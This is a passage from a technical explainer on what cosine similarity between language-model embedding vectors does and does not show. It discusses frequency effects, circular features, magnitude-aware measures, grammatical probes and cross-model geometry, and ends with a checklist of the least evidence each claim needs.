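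The same angle can also mean different things for common and rare words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cosines between BERT vectors understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, even after controlling for words with several meanings. An angle can also be small because the baseline is high, meaning that even unrelated words have a high cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a check for whether a high baseline makes cosine unreliable in a given encoder.

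Some features also need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models arrange days and months in circles and use the whole circle in their calculations. Suppose each month's vector is a shared "month" vector of length 1 plus a point on a perpendicular circle of radius 1. January and February then have a cosine of 0.93, January and April 0.5, and January and July 0. January and July look unrelated if we measure only the angle between them, although they belong to the same category and are opposite each other on the circle. The cosines between all pairs of months would reveal the circle.

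### When length matters

Ignoring length matters little when studying what attention and feed-forward layers receive. It matters more when comparing unembedding vectors as predictions, where the dot product is the better measure. Length and angle also aren't always independent, because in some early layers the angles between token vectors partly predict the vectors' lengths.

Parupudi (2026), in *Magnitude Matters*, argues for measures that keep length. One of them is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

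(x · y) / (|x|² + |y|² − |x · y|)

For (1, 0) and (2, 0), this measure gives 2 / (1 + 4 − 2) = 0.67, while the cosine is 1. With four sentence encoders, it and a similar measure had a lower squared error than cosine on tests of paraphrase and inference. They had no significant advantage on SICK and STS-B, two sets of graded similarity ratings.

The lower error doesn't show that length carries meaning. If two vectors are equally long and have a positive cosine c, the formula reduces to c / (2 − c), which turns 0.8 into 0.67 and 0.5 into 0.33. It ranks such pairs as cosine does but gives lower values, which reduces the error whenever cosine is too high for unrelated sentences. Sentence encoders are also weak evidence about single tokens, because they are often trained to make whole-sentence vectors comparable.

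### Relations that appear after a projection

In *She bought fresh bread*, *bread* is the object of *bought*, but the two words don't need similar vectors for a model to represent this. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which learns a projection of word vectors from sentences with known grammatical trees. After the projection, the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them in the tree. These vectors would satisfy it exactly:

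| Word | Projected vector |
|---|---|
| *bought* | (0, 0, 0) |
| *she* | (1, 0, 0) |
| *bread* | (0, 1, 0) |
| *fresh* | (0, 1, 1) |

*Bought* and *bread* have a squared distance of 1 because the tree links them directly. For *she* and *fresh* it is 3, because the path between them runs through *bought* and *bread*. The probe recovered much of the tree from vectors in ELMo and BERT, but the angles between the original vectors need not reflect it.

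Distance alone doesn't distinguish a subject from an object. In 2020, Chi, Hewitt and Manning found that the differences between the vectors of linked words in multilingual BERT tended to group by grammatical relation, even across languages. The polar probe, which Diego-Simón and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this idea in training. The distance between two projected words indicates whether they are linked, and the direction of their difference indicates the relation. In the example, *she* − *bought* is (1, 0, 0) and *bread* − *bought* is (0, 1, 0), so the subject and object lie in different directions from the verb.

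Angles are informative again here, but they are angles between differences between token vectors, measured after a projection trained to find grammar. The projection might also learn shortcuts, such as linking each word to its neighbour, so it needs the same controls as a part-of-speech classifier. Even a successful projection doesn't show that the model uses the grammatical relation.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same information

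The most direct test of whether angles predict useful information uses sentence vectors. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) used four encoders from the BERT family to represent each sentence in three ways: the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special marker at the start, and the vector of one random token. They measured the cosines between the three versions of each sentence, then trained linear classifiers on each version for 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning.

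In Electra and DeBERTa, the start-marker vector was almost perpendicular to the average, yet the two gave similar results on most kinds of task. The random-token vector was very close in angle to the average but often did much worse. In RoBERTa, all three were close in angle and their results differed widely. These are the scores for recognising whether a word such as *herself* agrees in gender with the word it refers to:

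| Encoder | Average | Start marker | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | 0.931 | 0.875 | 0.682 |
| RoBERTa | 0.696 | 0.336 | 0.564 |

RoBERTa's start marker scored exactly 0.336 on several of the grammar tasks. If the scores are F1 averaged over two equally common answers, a classifier that always gives the same answer would get about 0.33. The classifier may therefore have learned nothing, in which case the score doesn't show that the marker lacks the information.

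The results for Electra are harder to dismiss. Nastase and Merlo trained a network on one kind of vector to recognise sentence structure, such as whether the subject and verb were singular or plural, and then tested it on the other kinds. It still worked well for BERT and Electra, so the perpendicular vectors must encode at least some of this information in the same way.

As with the nouns and verbs earlier, a classifier can give no weight to the entries that determine the angle. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) are 89 degrees apart but have the same third entry. If the first two entries depend only on how the vector was made, and not on the sentence, centring each kind of vector separately would remove them. Nastase and Merlo compared uncentred vectors, so part of the right angle may come from such a constant difference.

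The study includes no decoders, and it compares different vectors for the same sentence, whereas a measurement of *bread* and *toast* compares the same kind of vector for different words. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding that cosines between word vectors partly match human ratings of similarity. Its warning against general conclusions still applies to single tokens. Two vectors separated by a small angle may not be equally informative about some property, and vectors at right angles may still have something in common.

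### Angles that models share

If angles were arbitrary, we would not expect them to be similar in separately trained models. Yao and colleagues accept that angles can describe one trained model, but argue that a broader claim needs evidence from other training runs.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) provide some of this evidence in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. They took the same 20,000 random tokens from models that share a tokeniser, calculated the cosine between every pair of token vectors in each model, and correlated one model's roughly 200 million cosines with another's. The correlations were low for Gemma 2 but high for most models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, even though those models have different numbers of dimensions. In the Llama 3 models with separate embedding and unembedding tables, only the cosines between unembedding vectors correlated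 well with those from models of other sizes.

That last difference may come from the random starting values that rare tokens partly keep. These values could last longer in a separate embedding table, where training directly updates a vector only when its token appears in the input.

The agreement between models also holds in small neighbourhoods. Lee, Weber and colleagues rebuilt each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and most tokens had similar weights in different models.

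However, these models are not all independent. Meta built the 11B vision model on the 8B text model and made the 1B and 3B models partly by pruning the 8B one, so some of the agreement in the Llama family comes from their shared origin. The four GPT-2 models are better evidence, but they also share training text, and common and rare words may separate in all of them. A stricter test would correlate centred cosines among words of similar frequency, in models trained from different random starts.

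Lee, Weber and colleagues also transferred steering vectors between models. Researchers add these vectors to the residual stream to make a behaviour more likely. The team used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to another's, then applied the map to the steering vector. Vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama models changed the 8B model's behaviour, such as how often it refused requests, and in most cases the effect was similar to that of the 8B model's own vectors. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models.

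The transfer shows that the models share structure, but it does not show that they share angles, because a fitted linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, as in the change from 90 to 11 degrees. A map limited to rotation and uniform scaling preserves angles, so if one worked equally well, that would be evidence for shared angles too. For anyone measuring the angle between *bread* and *toast*, the correlations between cosines are therefore more relevant than the transfer.

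### The least evidence for each claim

Every claim in this checklist needs a named model, layer and kind of vector, and a baseline measured on the same three. Claims about unembedding vectors also need a note on whether the measurement includes the final normalisation's learned scales.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| *Bread* and *toast* are related in this model | Their centred cosine is higher than that of nearly all random pairs of similar frequency, and the researcher chose the pair in advance. |
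| Synonyms are close together | Many synonym pairs have higher cosines than matched controls, and separate lists show whether opposites and words that occur together do too. |
| Words of one class tend to have similar directions | The mean cosine is higher within classes than between them, by more than when the researcher shuffles the words' labels. Frequency and the number of occurrences are matched. |
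| Words of one class form a separate group | The silhouette score of the original vectors is clearly positive and higher than with shuffled labels. A two-dimensional map is not enough. |
| The model distinguishes two classes | A classifier succeeds on words it has not seen and beats the control with random labels. This needs no claim about angles. |
| A head attends more to similar words | Attention rises with the centred cosine of the vectors entering the layer, across many words, with their positions swapped. The result holds for new words. |
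| A head uses the similarity | Changing the matching directions in the queries or keys moves attention more than equally large changes in other directions. |
| The result is not specific to one model | The same pattern appears in models trained independently from different random starts. |
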